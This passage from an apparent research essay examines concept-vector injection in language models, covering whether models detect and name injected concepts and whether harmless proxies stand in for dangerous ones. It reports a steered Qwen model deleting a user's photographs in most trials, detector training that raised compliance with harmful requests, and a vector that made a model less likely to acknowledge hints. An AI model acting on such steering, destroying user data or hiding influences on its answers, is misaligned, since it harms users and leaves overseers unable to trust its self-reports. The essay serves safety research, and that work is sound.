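| Music | 22.5% |
| Anger | 16.7% |
| Fear | 15.8% |
| Bread | No trace |
| Sadness | No trace |
| Pain | No trace |

The results do not consistently separate harmless concepts from distressing ones. Anger and fear left a trace, while bread did not. On another measure, where the model chose between two answers, bread produced a small shift in one set-up, and sadness produced a shift of the same size in another.

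The traces also appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, with or without its adapter, and seldom changed its answer. When the models described their state in their own words, none named any injected concept more often than the text alone would explain. A team might conclude that everyday concepts reach a model's reports if it tested only "calm", and that they don't if it tested only "bread".

### When a milder concept replaces a harsher one

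A team that didn't want to inject a pain vector might use a sadness vector instead, because the two are close. Ferrara's results show that this substitution could work in one experiment and fail in another. When Qwen2.5-32B chose between deleting a user's photographs and pressing a switch that did nothing, it deleted the photographs in 56.2% of trials with the pain vector and 55.9% with the sadness vector. When the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, it deleted them in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector but only 29.2% with the sadness vector.

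The team could not have known in advance which comparison would fail to show the difference. If it had injected only sadness, its estimate of pain's effect would have been almost exactly right with the switch but 51 points too small with the lamp.

Training a model to name some injected concepts doesn't reliably teach it to name others. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to name six kinds of injection: pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and one random vector. On new tasks, it named all six every time. With the same wording, it named sadness, anger, calm, music and a second random vector in at most 6% of trials. Llama, trained in a similar way, never named any of these five.

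The mistakes could mislead someone who relied on the reports. Qwen labelled sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70% of trials, and it reported nothing for calm. A model trained only on harmless states might likewise mistake a dangerous state for the most similar harmless one, or miss it. Ferrara tried only one split of states per model, and the training never rewarded naming the new states, so a different method might do better.

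Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) got better results with far more concepts in *Steering Awareness*. They trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Their best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the right concept in 71.2%, with no false positives. Before training, it detected 7.9%.

But the researchers made the new concepts' vectors with the same method as the training vectors. They also tested vectors calculated in other ways for Gemma 2 9B. Detection rates were 64% to 96% for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to those from the training method, and at most 9% for methods with a similarity of about 0.3 or less. A detector trained on harmless words might therefore recognize a weapons vector made by the training method but miss one made another way.

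### Pain is distressing but not dangerous

Pain is an imperfect substitute for the concepts that worry a reviewer most. A model can discuss pain freely, whereas a company trains it to refuse help with a nerve agent. If that training makes models less willing to report injections of forbidden subjects, a pain experiment could miss the effect. Ferrara found little overlap between the pain vector and the difference between requests that assistants usually decline and matched harmless ones. The largest cosine similarity was 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B. (He didn't check that this difference controls refusals.)

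In a preliminary experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a concept closer to a dangerous one. They computed a vector from the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a version that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly *misaligned*, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways well beyond the training task. They then injected the vector into the original model.

The vector raised the probability of "yes" to the injection question by only 2.0 points on average, compared with 16.6 points for questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Only one of the 24 prompts gave a promising result, with a rise of 32.9 points compared with 0.7 for the control questions.

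The researchers do not interpret these results as detection, and they had not confirmed that the vector represents misalignment rather than some other effect of the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't establish whether models detect dangerous concepts less often than everyday ones. It is still a useful example for publication, because the team reported its findings as changes in probability and readers can follow the argument without the vector.

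### Are harmless artifacts safe to release?

A team can avoid every harmful concept and still weaken a model's safeguards. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Qwen2.5-32B to detect injected vectors, it complied with 23 of 100 harmful requests, up from 1, even with no vector active. They had mixed ordinary instructions into the training to protect the models' other abilities, but Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics still fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

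They think the refusals weakened because even light fine-tuning can damage them, so training on another harmless task might have had a similar effect. The cause matters less for a release decision than the result. Someone looking for an uncensored model has easier options, but another researcher might download the detector and put it in a chatbot without ever discovering that it refuses less often.

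Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors made for purposes unrelated to refusal can also make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) warns that vectors with benign aims can interfere with refusals. Testing a vector's effect on refusals is therefore worthwhile even when the concept is harmless.

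For methods that strengthen introspection, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends checking whether the model starts making unusual claims under prompts that tend to make models invent things, as well as running the refusal test. A model that has only become more willing to say "yes" might pass the refusal test but fail this second check.

A vector's measured effect on refusals can depend on the test prompts. On the 500 trick prompts, the team's always-on bias vector reduced refusals only from 10.0% to 9.4%, a difference well within the range of chance. But the unaltered model already gave full or partial answers to 89.2% of those prompts, so refusals had little room to fall. Plain harmful requests, which the unaltered model nearly always refuses, would reveal any drop in refusals more clearly.

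The bias vector made the model better at reporting injected words, but it also made it worse at two other kinds of self-report, which a refusal test would not detect. The team gave the model questions with hints and looked at cases where a hint had changed its answer. On one test, the model acknowledged the hint in 37.5% of such cases without the vector and 21.5% with it. The rate at which it recognised that someone else had written part of its answer also fell, from 36.3% to 16.1%. A team that releases such a vector should disclose these effects, because someone might otherwise use it to try to make a model more honest.

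### What harmless concepts can establish

Tests with everyday words are enough to show that a mechanism exists. If a model reports when the concept "garlic" is injected and gives no false alarms, it can detect at least some changes to its activations, regardless of how it responds to injected weapon concepts.

Harmless concepts can also help locate the mechanism, even when the model fails to detect them. Gemma3-27B detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. Macar and colleagues found that, for both words, the same feature in layer 45 promoted the default "no", and earlier features suppressed that feature. Switching off the earlier features roughly doubled the layer 45 feature's activity across the six words they examined. The earlier features suppressed it less for rarely detected words, which may be why the model missed them.

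A harmful concept would probably pass through the same late feature. It is less certain to pass through the same earlier features, because some of those respond to particular subjects, such as geology for "granite" and astronomy for "constellations". A map based on everyday words could miss features that respond to weapons.

Tests on everyday words can't establish the detection rate for a particular dangerous concept. Rates for individual words range from 0% to 100%, so a 38% average is a poor guide to the rate for "nerve agent", and testing more harmless words would only make the average for harmless words more precise. A model that misses a few everyday concepts may still detect dangerous ones.

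If a developer needs the rate for one dangerous concept, someone has to inject that concept, but the study can be much smaller than a survey of harmful concepts. With 100 independent trials, the margin of error for that one vector, model and prompt would be at most about 10 percentage points. The team could then publish the rate, the number of trials and the false positive rate, and withhold the vector.
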